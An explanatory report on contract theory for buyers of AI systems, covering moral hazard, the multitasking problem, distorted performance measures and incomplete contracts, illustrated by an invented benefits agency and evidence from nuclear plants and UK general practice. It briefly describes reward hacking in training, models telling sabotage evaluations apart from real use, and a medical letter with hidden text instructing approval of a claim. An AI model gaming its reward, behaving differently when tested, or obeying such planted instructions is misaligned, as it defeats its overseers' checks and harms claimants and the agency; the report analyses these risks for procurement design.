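# Writing contracts that reward safety properties which are hard to measure

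## What is the buyer paying for, and why is safety hard to write into a contract?

Contract theory studies how one party can pay another to act on its behalf when the two want different things. Textbooks call the party who pays the principal and the party who acts the agent. This report calls them the buyer and the seller, which is plainer and keeps "agent" for software. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on contract theory. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that prize, starts from the problem that the buyer cannot directly observe what the seller does, so the seller can raise its own profit in ways that lower the value the two create together.

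Buyers of AI systems face this difficulty with a product that few of them can inspect. Suppose a public agency pays up to $20 million a year for an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text. The price is a fixed $18 million plus a performance fee of up to $2 million. The AI agent drafts decisions on benefit claims, and it opens case files, requests documents and updates records in the agency's own systems. The agency measures how quickly the drafts arrive and how often human auditors who check a sample find the drafts correct. It does not measure what the AI agent does when nobody is watching, or how it responds to rare or hostile inputs, such as an uploaded medical letter with hidden text that instructs the system to approve the claim.

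The agency is invented, but its fee is an ordinary size. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, looked at defence contracts whose fees depended on the buyer's judgment. Its report *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that nearly all of them set aside 2 to 15 percent of the contract's value for the fee, and an estimated 15 percent of the contracts set aside 10 percent.

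### Effort the buyer cannot see

If the drafts get worse in March, the cases may have been harder, the seller may have been unlucky, or it may have moved its best engineers to another customer. The agency sees only the result, which depends on both effort and chance. Because the agency can't see the effort itself, the seller is tempted to put in less of it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

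*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) models this temptation in AI services, where a provider can promise an expensive AI model and silently send requests to a cheaper one. Outputs vary between attempts anyway, so a bad answer is only weak evidence of cheating. In benchmark data for two older Claude models, the expensive one solved 61 percent of tasks and the cheaper one 50 percent, but the expensive one cost about 3.4 times as much to run (27.03 against 8.05 in the benchmark's cost figures). Suppose a client pays a fixed sum per solved task and leaves after one solution. To get that solution, the provider expects to spend about 44 (27.03 / 0.61) with the expensive model and about 16 (8.05 / 0.50) with the cheaper one. The payment is the same either way, so the provider gains by cheating. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes does not help if the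 client leaves at the first failure, because that client never pays and the provider again has no reason to bear the higher cost. The paper cites documented drops in the quality of deployed services, which show that quality can fall after signing but are weak evidence that any provider lowers it on purpose.

A buyer who sees what the seller is doing may still be unable to make payment depend on it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences separates three hurdles: the buyer has to observe the action, the parties have to describe it in advance, and a court has to be able to verify that it happened. A fact is contractible, meaning that payment can depend on it, when both parties can observe it and can prove it to a court or arbitrator. Caseworkers at the agency might notice over some months that the AI agent closes difficult files suspiciously fast, and they might be right about the reason. Unless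 they can prove this to an arbitrator, the agency cannot dock a fee for it, though it can complain or decline to renew the contract.

### Alignment and robustness as things to buy

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. It is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably under unusual inputs, attack or changed conditions. Neither term has a settled meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of alignment that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but adds that researchers in practice work only on behaviour, because they still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. A buyer could in principle observe behaviour, but it most wants to secure how the system behaves when the buyer cannot observe it.

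The agency delegates to a firm by contract, and the firm then delegates to a model by training it to produce that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat training as a kind of contract, with the reward function (the rule that scores the model's actions during training) in place of pay. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They argue that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what must happen in every circumstance that matters. Designers cannot think of everything, and they cannot express or enforce some of what they do think of. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve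 LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, since nobody can write down the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, as a complete contract would require.

A purchase contract creates incentives only for the seller, not for the model. The seller receives the $2 million and decides how to reward the model in training. More money can induce the seller to test harder, hire better people or delay a release, but a diligent seller can still deliver a misaligned model. The model's conduct, good or bad, is therefore imperfect evidence of how careful the seller was.

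### Four obstacles

**Alignment covers many behaviours.** *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) divides alignment into 37 behaviours in six categories and scores 24 leading models on them using 904 scenarios. It counts robustness as one of the six categories, but other authors treat it as a separate property, so a drafter who uses these terms has to choose whose definitions to follow. The aims also conflict. An AI agent that refuses every doubtful request looks harmless but is useless to a claimant with an unusual, honest case. A clause that demands "an aligned system" is too vague to settle which behaviours are required, and one that lists the 37 behaviours leaves out any others that matter.

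Buyers faced this problem long before AI. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door. Coal has many potential impurities, and the parties cannot specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it.

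**Serious failures are rare.** Suppose the AI agent handles 200,000 claims a year. A careful seller's system makes an average of one disastrous error per million claims, and a careless seller's makes five. If the errors are independent, the careful seller would earn a yearly bonus for "no serious incidents" about 82 percent of the time, and the careless seller would earn it about 37 percent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. For the same average rate, clustering makes years without an error more common and increases the number of errors in the other years.

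The buyer can test for failures instead of waiting for them, but a test covers only the conditions the tester thought of. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the logical point that passing ever more sophisticated tests is evidence about the tested conditions and cannot rule out different behaviour elsewhere. A system may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that two Claude models, when asked, could tell its simulated sabotage scenarios from records of real use. On more ordinary coding tasks, the models it tried did hardly better than chance. The models therefore showed this ability on the tests designed to catch misconduct, which are the ones a safety buyer would most like to rely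 on.

**The seller knows more than the buyer.** Moral hazard concerns what the seller does after signing. A buyer can also go wrong before signing by choosing a seller whose weaknesses it cannot see, a problem economists call adverse selection. The usual remedy is to ask the seller for information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when US state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete a standard questionnaire of 23 open questions. Of 39 completed questionnaires, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Others made claims such as 90 percent accuracy in internal testing, without describing the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

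These forms were voluntary and mostly public, so a vendor who filled one in candidly would also have informed its competitors and possibly opposing lawyers. Some vendors may tell a customer more in private, but a buyer cannot assume that the missing numbers exist. Sellers often have general scores for a model, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that such scores support claims only about the model. The seller would also need evidence on who uses the system at the benefits agency, for which tasks and under what oversight, to support claims about its use there.

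**The system changes after delivery.** A seller who hosts an AI system, unlike one who delivers an aircraft engine, can replace the underlying model, edit its standing instructions or reroute requests at any time, often with good reason. One vendor in the sample that Kuehnert and colleagues examined wrote only that updates occurred "frequently". Officials told the researchers they worried about how systems might evolve and whether vendors would keep training them on city data. An agency that audits its AI agent in January may be paying for a different one by December. Freezing the version would keep the audited system in place, but it would also mean refusing security repairs while attackers keep learning.

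### Who bears the risk, and who judges

Buyers can choose from several standard contract types, which differ mainly in who bears which risk and who judges whether the seller did well.

| Contract type | What the seller receives | Who bears which risk | Who judges performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | A price agreed at signing | Seller: cost overruns. Buyer: that a product within the specification still fails to meet its need | Buyer, who accepts or rejects delivery against the specification |
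| Cost reimbursement | Its allowable costs, often plus a fee | Buyer: cost overruns, up to an agreed ceiling | Buyer, who mainly checks the costs |
| Incentive fee | Profit that rises or falls by a formula fixed in advance | Both share cost overruns; seller also risks profit on measured delivery or performance | No one uses discretion: buyer applies the formula to the measurements |
| Award fee | A base payment plus whatever share of a fixed pool the buyer grants | Seller: an unfavourable judgment. Cost risk follows the underlying contract | Buyer's officials, after the event |
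| Performance-based | Payment for stated results, by whatever method | Seller: that its methods fail. Buyer: that it named the wrong results | Buyer or an inspector, against measures named in the contract |

The contract types overlap. A buyer can add an incentive fee or an award fee to either a fixed price or reimbursed costs. "Performance-based" describes how the parties state the work, and a performance-based contract can use any of several payment methods.

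Under an incentive fee on cost, profit equals the target profit plus the seller's share times (target cost minus actual cost). The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a weapons maker with a target cost of $900 million, a target profit of $100 million and a share of 20 percent. If it overruns by $100 million, its profit falls to $80 million. The strength of an incentive is how much the seller's pay changes when the measured result changes by one unit, which here is 20 cents for each dollar of cost. The benefits agency could use the same kind of formula for quality. If it paid out the $2 million evenly as audited accuracy rose from 90 to 98 percent, the seller would earn $250,000 for each percentage point.

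The size of an award fee depends on the buyer's judgment of the seller's work. In the defence procedure that GAO describes, officials report on the work, typically every six months. A board recommends a rating after hearing the seller's own account, if the seller wants to give one. A senior official, usually from outside the programme, then sets the amount.

US federal rules limit how agencies can pay for AI. Under Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the government's purchasing regulation, agencies must generally buy commercial services at a fixed price. They may add an award fee or a performance incentive if it depends on factors other than cost, so the benefits agency's $18 million plus $2 million is allowed. A system built to order could qualify for cost reimbursement, but an April 2026 executive order requires the heads of most civilian agencies to approve a written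 justification for such contracts of $10 million or more, with exceptions for research and emergencies.

The same rules recommend award fees for work too complex or uncertain for the buyer to set objective targets in advance. Work on alignment and robustness fits that description fairly well, but the Pentagon has a history of paying most of the available fee whatever the outcome, which is a reason for caution. The rules also require the buyer to define its objectives in terms of cost, schedule and technical performance, so an agency that wants to reward safe conduct has to present it as technical performance.

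The benefits agency could most easily tie the whole $2 million to speed and audited accuracy, which it already measures and could defend before an arbitrator. The fee would then reward the seller for assigning engineers to produce faster drafts, but not for assigning them to work on hostile inputs. This incentive to shift effort toward the measured work is known as the multitasking problem.

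## Why does paying for measured results draw effort away from unmeasured ones?

Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expect the teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to teach what the test covers and neglect the rest, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used this dispute as an example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which gave the multitasking problem its standard mathematical form. They worked out when the critics are right, which can happen even if the scores are accurate.

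The model fits the benefits agency with little change. Task 1 is producing correct drafts quickly. Task 2 is safety work, such as testing how the AI agent responds to a letter with hidden instructions. The agency measures only Task 1.

### From effort to the best bonus

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t₁, t₂ | The seller's extra effort on output and on safety, beyond the minimum that the fixed price already secures |
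| B | The value of that effort to the buyer; B₁ and B₂ are the value of one more unit of output and of safety |
| C | The seller's cost, minus anything it gains from the work for its own reasons; C₁ and C₂ are the cost of one more unit of output and of safety |
| C₁₁, C₂₂ | How fast the cost of a further unit climbs as the seller does more of the same task |
| C₁₂ | How much dearer a unit of one task becomes when the seller does more of the other |
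| a, b | The bonus per unit of measured output, and the fixed payment |
| s² | The variance of the noise in the measurement |
| r | How strongly the seller dislikes risk |

The agency sees t₁ plus random noise, and it pays the seller *a* times that measurement, plus *b*. Holmström and Milgrom had proved in an earlier paper that this linear contract is the best one when a seller adjusts its effort continuously and the results accumulate over a period such as a quarter.

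The seller's payoff is its expected pay minus its cost and minus a charge for bearing risk:

a·t₁ + b − C − ½·r·s²·a²

The buyer gets B minus the same expected pay. Adding the two payoffs cancels the pay and leaves the joint surplus, B − C − ½·r·s²·a². The parties can use b to divide this surplus however they like, so both gain from choosing the bonus that makes it largest.

Suppose the seller does some of both kinds of work. It adds output until the cost of one more unit equals the bonus for that unit, so C₁ = a. It receives no bonus for safety work, so it adds that work until the net cost of one more unit is zero, so C₂ = 0. The seller may still do a good deal of safety work, because C is net of its own gains from that work, such as a better reputation with other customers.

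Now let the agency raise the bonus by enough to get one more unit of output. If the two tasks compete for the same engineers, C₁₂ is positive and safety work has become dearer. The seller cuts it back by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, which returns C₂ to zero. The buyer gains B₁ in output and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ in safety. Against that net gain stand the seller's cost of the extra unit, which equals a, and the cost of extra risk. To get the extra unit, the agency has to raise the bonus by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and every unit of that rise adds r·s²·a to the cost of risk. At the best bonus, gain and cost are equal:

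B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ = a + a·r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for a gives the formula in Holmström and Milgrom's paper:

**a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

The numerator is the value of another unit of output minus the value of the safety work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when measurement is noisy and the seller dislikes risk. A large AI firm may hardly notice the risk in a $2 million fee, in which case r is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1. The evidence for the risk term is also weak. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) explains that the standard test looks for weaker incentive pay in more uncertain settings, a pattern that empirical studies have not reliably found. The displacement in the numerator does not depend on risk.

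### A worked example

Suppose there is no risk and each unit of either task is worth 1 to the agency. The work costs the seller ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂, and the seller gains ½ from each unit of safety work for its own reasons. The seller then chooses t₁ and t₂ so that t₁ + ½t₂ = a and t₂ + ½t₁ = ½, which gives t₁ = (4a − 1)/3 and t₂ = 2(1 − a)/3.

| Payment | Output effort | Safety effort | Joint surplus |
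|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no bonus | 0 | ½ | 0.625 |
| Bonus of ½ on output | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.667 |
| Bonus of 1 on output | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Bonus of 1 on each task, if the agency could measure safety | ⅓ | 1⅓ | 1.167 |

A bonus of 1 pays the seller exactly what output is worth. It would be the right bonus if output were the only task, but here it leads the seller to drop the safety work, and the two parties together would do better with no bonus. The formula gives a best bonus of 1 − 1·½ = ½. This adds only 0.042 to the surplus from a flat payment, while being able to measure safety would add another 0.5. An agency with a limited budget for designing this contract should therefore spend most of it on measuring safety.

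As safety becomes more valuable, the best bonus given by the formula, 1 − ½B₂, shrinks. It falls to ¼ when safety is worth 1.5 times as much as output. In this example a bonus of ¼ or less is too small to produce any extra output, so from that point on the agency can do no better than a flat payment. The formula doesn't reach zero until safety is worth twice as much as output, but it holds only while the seller does some of both tasks. At twice the value, a flat payment yields a surplus of 1.125, a bonus of ½ yields 1, and a bonus of 1 yields 0.5.

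All of this depends on the seller having its own reasons to take care. If it gained nothing from safety work, it would do none under a flat payment, so a bonus would displace nothing. The best bonus would then be 1, however much the agency valued safety. A flat payment can only protect care that already exists, so before giving up a bonus, an agency needs some idea of whether its seller is careful, which is the hardest thing for it to learn before signing.

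### When a flat payment is best

Holmström and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and can divide them freely between punctuality and detail. Even a small bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to spend every hour on punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom offer this as the reason late-completion clauses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial building, where buyers can specify and check quality.

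An AI seller fits these assumptions only partly. A security specialist can't switch to speeding up drafts as easily as a builder can hurry, and an AI agent that nobody has tested against hostile inputs still has some value. When effort moves less freely between tasks, a modest bonus can still make sense, as it does in the worked example.

Noise can also make a flat payment better than any bonus, and the switch is abrupt. In the example, a flat payment overtakes the best bonus once r·s² passes 4/9. Just below that point the best bonus is still 0.375, and just above it the best bonus is zero. The jump occurs because a bonus has to reach a certain size before it changes the seller's behaviour at all, and a bonus that large already exposes the seller to substantial risk. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied a related class of contracts and found the best ones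 generally "fragile" to small changes. An agency with only rough guesses for these quantities should therefore distrust any precise figure for the best bonus.

Ownership, however, can be a reason to strengthen incentives for measured output. Holmström and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. They argue that the franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and would spend too much effort protecting it without a strong short-term incentive. An AI firm that keeps ownership of its model resembles the franchisee, since it bears part of the loss when the model's reputation suffers. This supports a stronger bonus on output, but only for failures that customers would discover and trace to the seller.

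### Rules and separate contracts

A buyer can also encourage unmeasured work by reducing what the seller gains from everything else. Holmström and Milgrom treat restrictions as a substitute for bonuses. Their example is an office that bans personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 percent of the working day. In their model, the employer should ban the activities that most easily take up too much time, even if some of them are more valuable than the ones it allows. It should also give more freedom to people with strong performance pay, because they have their own reason to get back to work. On this view, a bureaucracy's rigid rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

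The benefits agency could drop the speed bonus and forbid the seller to reassign the engineers who work on hostile inputs or to add features between audits. It can check compliance from staffing records and release notes, without measuring safety. But these rules also block reassignments and features that would have been worthwhile.

By the same logic, Holmström and Milgrom find that a buyer who can divide many small tasks between two equally able people should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure ones. The first gets strong incentives. The second gets weaker incentives and a somewhat lighter load, and has no well-paid task to draw effort away from the hard-to-measure ones. The agency would therefore hire one firm to draft decisions, with the chance of a bonus, and another to attack the system for a flat fee.

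If the costs in the worked example separate cleanly and the second firm has the same ½ of care, surplus rises from 0.667 to 1.125. Part of that gain comes from the second firm's extra capacity. The split is less clean in practice, because only the drafting firm can repair the weaknesses that the attacking firm finds, and repairs take engineers away from output. Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a buyer can group tasks, and they give quality and quantity in production as tasks that may be inseparable. *Teams versus individual accountability* (Corts, 2007) shows that in some circumstances several people should share the badly measured tasks. Joint accountability can work better when multitask problems are severe or risk matters little, which could well describe a large AI seller.

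### Measures that point in the wrong direction

So far the agency has measured one task and not the other. Most real measures reflect every task to some degree, but in the wrong proportions. The economist George Baker analysed this case in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002).

Suppose each unit of effort on task i adds fᵢ to the buyer's true value and gᵢ to the measured score, and effort costs the seller ½t₁² + ½t₂². A bonus of a on the score leads the seller to put a·gᵢ into each task. The best bonus is

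a = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂² + r·s²)

If risk costs nothing, the best bonus achieves cos²θ of the attainable surplus, where θ is the angle between the list of f's and the list of g's. The buyer can change the bonus to correct a score that is too large or too small overall, but this does not change the angle.

If output and safety are equally valuable, f = (1, 1). A score that reflects output alone has g = (1, 0) and achieves half the attainable surplus. A score that gives safety half its proper weight, g = (1, ½), achieves 90 percent. If the seller raises the score by neglecting safety, with g = (1, −1), the best bonus is zero. A crude safety measure is therefore very valuable, provided the seller can raise it only by doing real safety work. That condition is hard to meet for AI. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 passed test answers to pupils to improve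 a performance rating, and they note that the chance to manipulate a measure can weaken the best bonus just as noise does.

In Baker's 1992 version, the seller learns something about the circumstances before it acts. How well the contract works then depends on whether effort raises the score most in the same circumstances in which it raises value most. If the seller can tell which files the auditors will sample, it will put its effort into those files. A buyer can easily miss this in past data. Accuracy scores and safe conduct may have risen together for years because each new model was better at both. That correlation does not show that what a seller would do to earn an accuracy bonus also improves safety.

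### When safety and output help each other

The exception is when more output makes safety work cheaper. C₁₂ is then negative, and the formula's term for displaced safety becomes a gain. With a cost of ½t₁² + ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂, the best bonus in the worked example rises to 1 + ½ = 1.5, which is more than output is worth to the agency. The surplus is then 2.67, compared with 2.5 for a bonus of 1. A seller might be in this position if it uses the same test suite to find ordinary errors and dangerous ones. Holmström and Milgrom stress that the saving has to be in the seller's costs. The agency has no reason to raise the bonus just because safe drafts are more useful to it than unsafe ones.

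From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers. The utilities had been paid regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners earned the market price for every unit of electricity, which gave them a much stronger incentive to produce, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at those the utilities kept, which removes nationwide trends. Safety improved at the sold reactors, as measured by unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the same sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours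 a year, according to Hausman's (2014) summary for the London School of Economics. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) reproduced the rise in output.

The evidence that safety improved is weaker, and Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for reactor emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The most cautious reading is that stronger incentives to produce did no visible harm to safety, which is still surprising if one expects such incentives always to draw effort away from it.

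Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor was extremely profitable and a safety incident could shut it down for a long time. In Baker's terms, electricity sold was a measure that already gave weight to safety. Hausman adds that the effect depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might disappear at a plant near the end of its life, which has little future profit to protect. The data also don't measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which the owner's liability is limited.

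### Unpaid care in British general practice

Family doctors in the United Kingdom had a pay scheme much more like the agency's performance fee. From April 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid practices for meeting targets on recorded care, such as checking the feet of patients with diabetes. It began with more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income, at least double the share the AI seller has at stake. A practice earned more points as the proportion of patients who received the care rose from a lower threshold to an upper one. According to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*, a point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second.

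In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) tracked the quality of care with and without financial incentives from 2001 to 2007 and compared it with projections from the trend before the scheme. The indicators without incentives matched their projections in the first year but were significantly below them by 2006–07, although quality still improved in absolute terms in both groups. The researchers concluded that the gains in incentivised care seemed to have come at the expense of "small detrimental effects" elsewhere.

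*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and put their results on a common scale.

| Indicators | Median change from trend after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Paid (83, then 72) | +6.1 percentage points | +0.7 |
| Never paid (19) | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Payment withdrawn (31) | −10.7 | −12.8 |

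The 19 unpaid indicators come from a single earlier study, apparently Doran's, so the review repeats that study's finding more than it confirms it. The shortfall reached 4.3 points for simple tasks such as recording blood pressure but was close to zero for treatments.

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence that the bonus caused it is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The scheme covered the whole country, which left no comparison group, and Doran and colleagues agreed in a reply to critics that a trial would have been better. The paid indicators also drifted back towards their old trend by the third year, so improvement may have been slowing everywhere, which could explain part of the shortfall on unpaid indicators. However, the study could also have understated the harm to unpaid care, because the researchers could study that care only where practices recorded it. For example,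 no indicator would show whether doctors spent less time listening to patients.

A buyer who tries a bonus and then goes back to a flat fee may lose more than the bonus gained. For indicators with data on both the start and end of payment, the loss after payment stopped was larger than the gain after it began. Some of this may reflect changes in what practices wrote down, since, as Ho and colleagues note, the data can't easily separate better care from better records.

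The payments were also a distorted measure in Baker's sense. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the money attached to 28 indicators with the expected benefit to patients and found no relationship. The likely reason is that the maximum payments broadly reflected the effort each indicator required (*Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England*).

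A reactor with a serious fault stopped earning money for its owners, but doctors lost nothing under their scheme by neglecting care it didn't pay for. The AI seller's position is closer to the doctors', because obeying hidden instructions in a letter doesn't slow the AI agent down, and it lowers audited accuracy only if that file is in the sample. The benefits agency could move the seller closer to the reactor owners' position by suspending the service, and payment for it, after a serious failure, but it would still have to find the failure.

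### The same model applied to training

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI training, with the developer as the buyer and the model as the party responding to incentives. It sets out to prove that reward hacking, the kind of score-chasing seen in the boat-racing game, is unavoidable.

They assume that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that training does change the model's behaviour, and that the model has limited resources to divide among them. In this setting "effort" means something like computation. A further assumption describes what the model maximises. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, says how far the training score drives its behaviour, and the remainder comes from the developer's aims as the model has absorbed them. If w is the true value of a quality and p is its weight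 in the score, the paper's distortion index is

D = λ·(p/w) + (1 − λ) for a quality the evaluation covers, and D = 1 − λ for one it does not.

If only one of two equally valuable qualities is covered, with p/w = 2 and λ = ½, the index is 1.5 for the covered quality and 0.5 for the other. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the model puts 90 percent of its effort into the covered quality and 10 percent into the other. An even split would be best, and this allocation loses about 11 percent of the attainable value.

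The main theorem, that uncovered qualities get less effort than they should, follows from these assumptions. It depends mostly on the assumption about what the model maximises, which gives every uncovered quality a reduced weight from the start. This assumption is not among the numbered axioms that Wang and Huang call undeniable. They also assume that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, which rules out the exception in Holmström and Milgrom's formula. They concede that the distortion shrinks if careful reasoning improves covered and uncovered qualities together.

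The index D shows which qualities lose out relative to others, but with three or more qualities, a value above 1 does not always mean that a quality gets too much effort. Wang and Huang state that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever D is above 1. However, if three equally valuable qualities have indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, the same square-root rule gives the middle one 12 percent of the effort, when it should get a third.

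Their boldest claim is that the number of things to evaluate in an AI agent grows roughly with the square of its number of tools, because any two tools can fail in combination. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 qualities to check, counting each tool alone and each pair, and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. This part of the argument holds if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, which seems likely.

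Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking gets worse "without bound" as coverage approaches zero. Their proof relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage falls. They cite their main theorem for this, but that theorem shows only that distortion exists. The index for an uncovered quality stays at 1 − λ however many tools there are. The total loss depends on the weights in the score, which they leave open. In the example above, half of all qualities are covered and the loss is 11 percent. If coverage falls to 1 percent and each covered quality keeps the same weight, the loss drops to about 2 percent, because so few qualities carry a reward that they can't draw much effort away from the rest. If the developer instead spreads the same total weight over the fewer covered qualities, the loss rises to about 80 percent. The second case may well be closer to real training, but it doesn't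 follow from the axioms.

They also dismiss the idea of judging an AI agent's whole performance with a single score, arguing that one number covers one dimension. But under Baker's analysis, a single score would cause no distortion if it weighted every quality as the developer does, and a score with hundreds of components could still direct effort to the wrong things. Nobody knows how to build the ideal score, but an overall judgment of the finished case file might come closer to it than a long list of separate checks.

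Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more and more tools to see whether the qualities outside the evaluation get worse. The result would matter to a buyer because a seller with $2 million that depends on speed and audited accuracy gains by giving those two qualities more weight in training. The model may then become worse at handling hostile inputs, even if the seller reassigns no engineers.

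## What can a buyer do when the contract cannot describe the quality it wants?

A bonus can reward only what the contract describes, and much of what the benefits agency wants from its AI agent will never be in the contract. Some gaps are oversights, like the ash in the power plant's coal. The parties leave other gaps on purpose, because a clause would cost more to write or enforce than it is worth or because they prefer to wait until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list these reasons and add that a party sometimes keeps quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal something the party wants to hide. For example, a seller who knows that its AI agent misreads handwritten forms has little reason to propose a clause about handwriting.

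### Who decides when a gap appears

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, built a theory of incomplete contracts around residual control rights, the rights to decide how an asset is used in any situation the contract does not cover. These rights normally belong to the asset's owner. The parties can renegotiate when such a situation arises, but the owner has the stronger bargaining position because it can go ahead without the other side's consent. Each party foresees this and puts less work into anything whose benefits the other could later claim through bargaining. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result, ownership should go to the party whose earlier decisions, which the contract does not specify, matter more to their joint profit.

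Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole criticized the foundations of this theory. They suggested that parties who cannot describe future actions could still write a contract in terms of what the outcomes will be worth to them. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) assesses their criticisms and offers a model that gives rigorous reasons for contracts to be incomplete. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) gives the more practical reply that a buyer typically cannot establish a breach just by claiming a loss, and has to bring evidence of what the seller did. The benefits agency would need the same kind of evidence if its AI agent started approving bad claims.

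### Cutting costs and improving quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used control rights to analyse when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees. In their model, the provider, whether contractor or employee, can put effort e into finding ways to cut costs, which save c(e) but lower quality by d(e). The provider can also put effort i into finding ways to improve quality, which add q(i) net of their running costs. The contract is loose enough to allow both kinds of innovation. Both sides can see what the provider has done, but neither can prove it to a court.

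A contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings. It has to negotiate with the government to earn anything from an improvement, and the two split the gain equally. An employee needs permission for both cost cuts and improvements. The government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea, so the employee bargains only over the share λ of the gain that would be lost without them, and receives half of that share.

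Each provider adds effort until one more unit earns what it costs, which is 1. In the table, c′, d′ and q′ are the saving, the damage and the improvement from one more unit of effort.

| Arrangement | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both sides together | c′ − d′ = 1 | q′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | ½q′ = 1 |
| In-house employee | ½λ(c′ − d′) = 1 | ½λq′ = 1 |

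The contractor ignores the damage d′ and therefore cuts costs too far, while the employee cuts them too little. Both do too little to improve quality, though the contractor does at least as much as the employee. Costs are always lower with the contractor, but quality may be higher or lower.

A numerical example shows that either outcome is possible. Suppose c(e) = 2√e, q(i) = 2√i and λ = ½, and each dollar saved destroys either 20 or 80 cents' worth of quality. The surplus is net of the provider's effort.

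| Arrangement | Cost saved (20¢) | Change in quality (20¢) | Surplus (20¢) | Cost saved (80¢) | Change in quality (80¢) | Surplus (80¢) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both sides | 1.6 | +1.68 | 1.64 | 0.4 | +1.68 | 1.04 |
| Private contractor | 2.0 | +0.60 | 1.35 | 2.0 | −0.60 | 0.15 |
| In-house employee | 0.4 | +0.42 | 0.72 | 0.1 | +0.42 | 0.46 |

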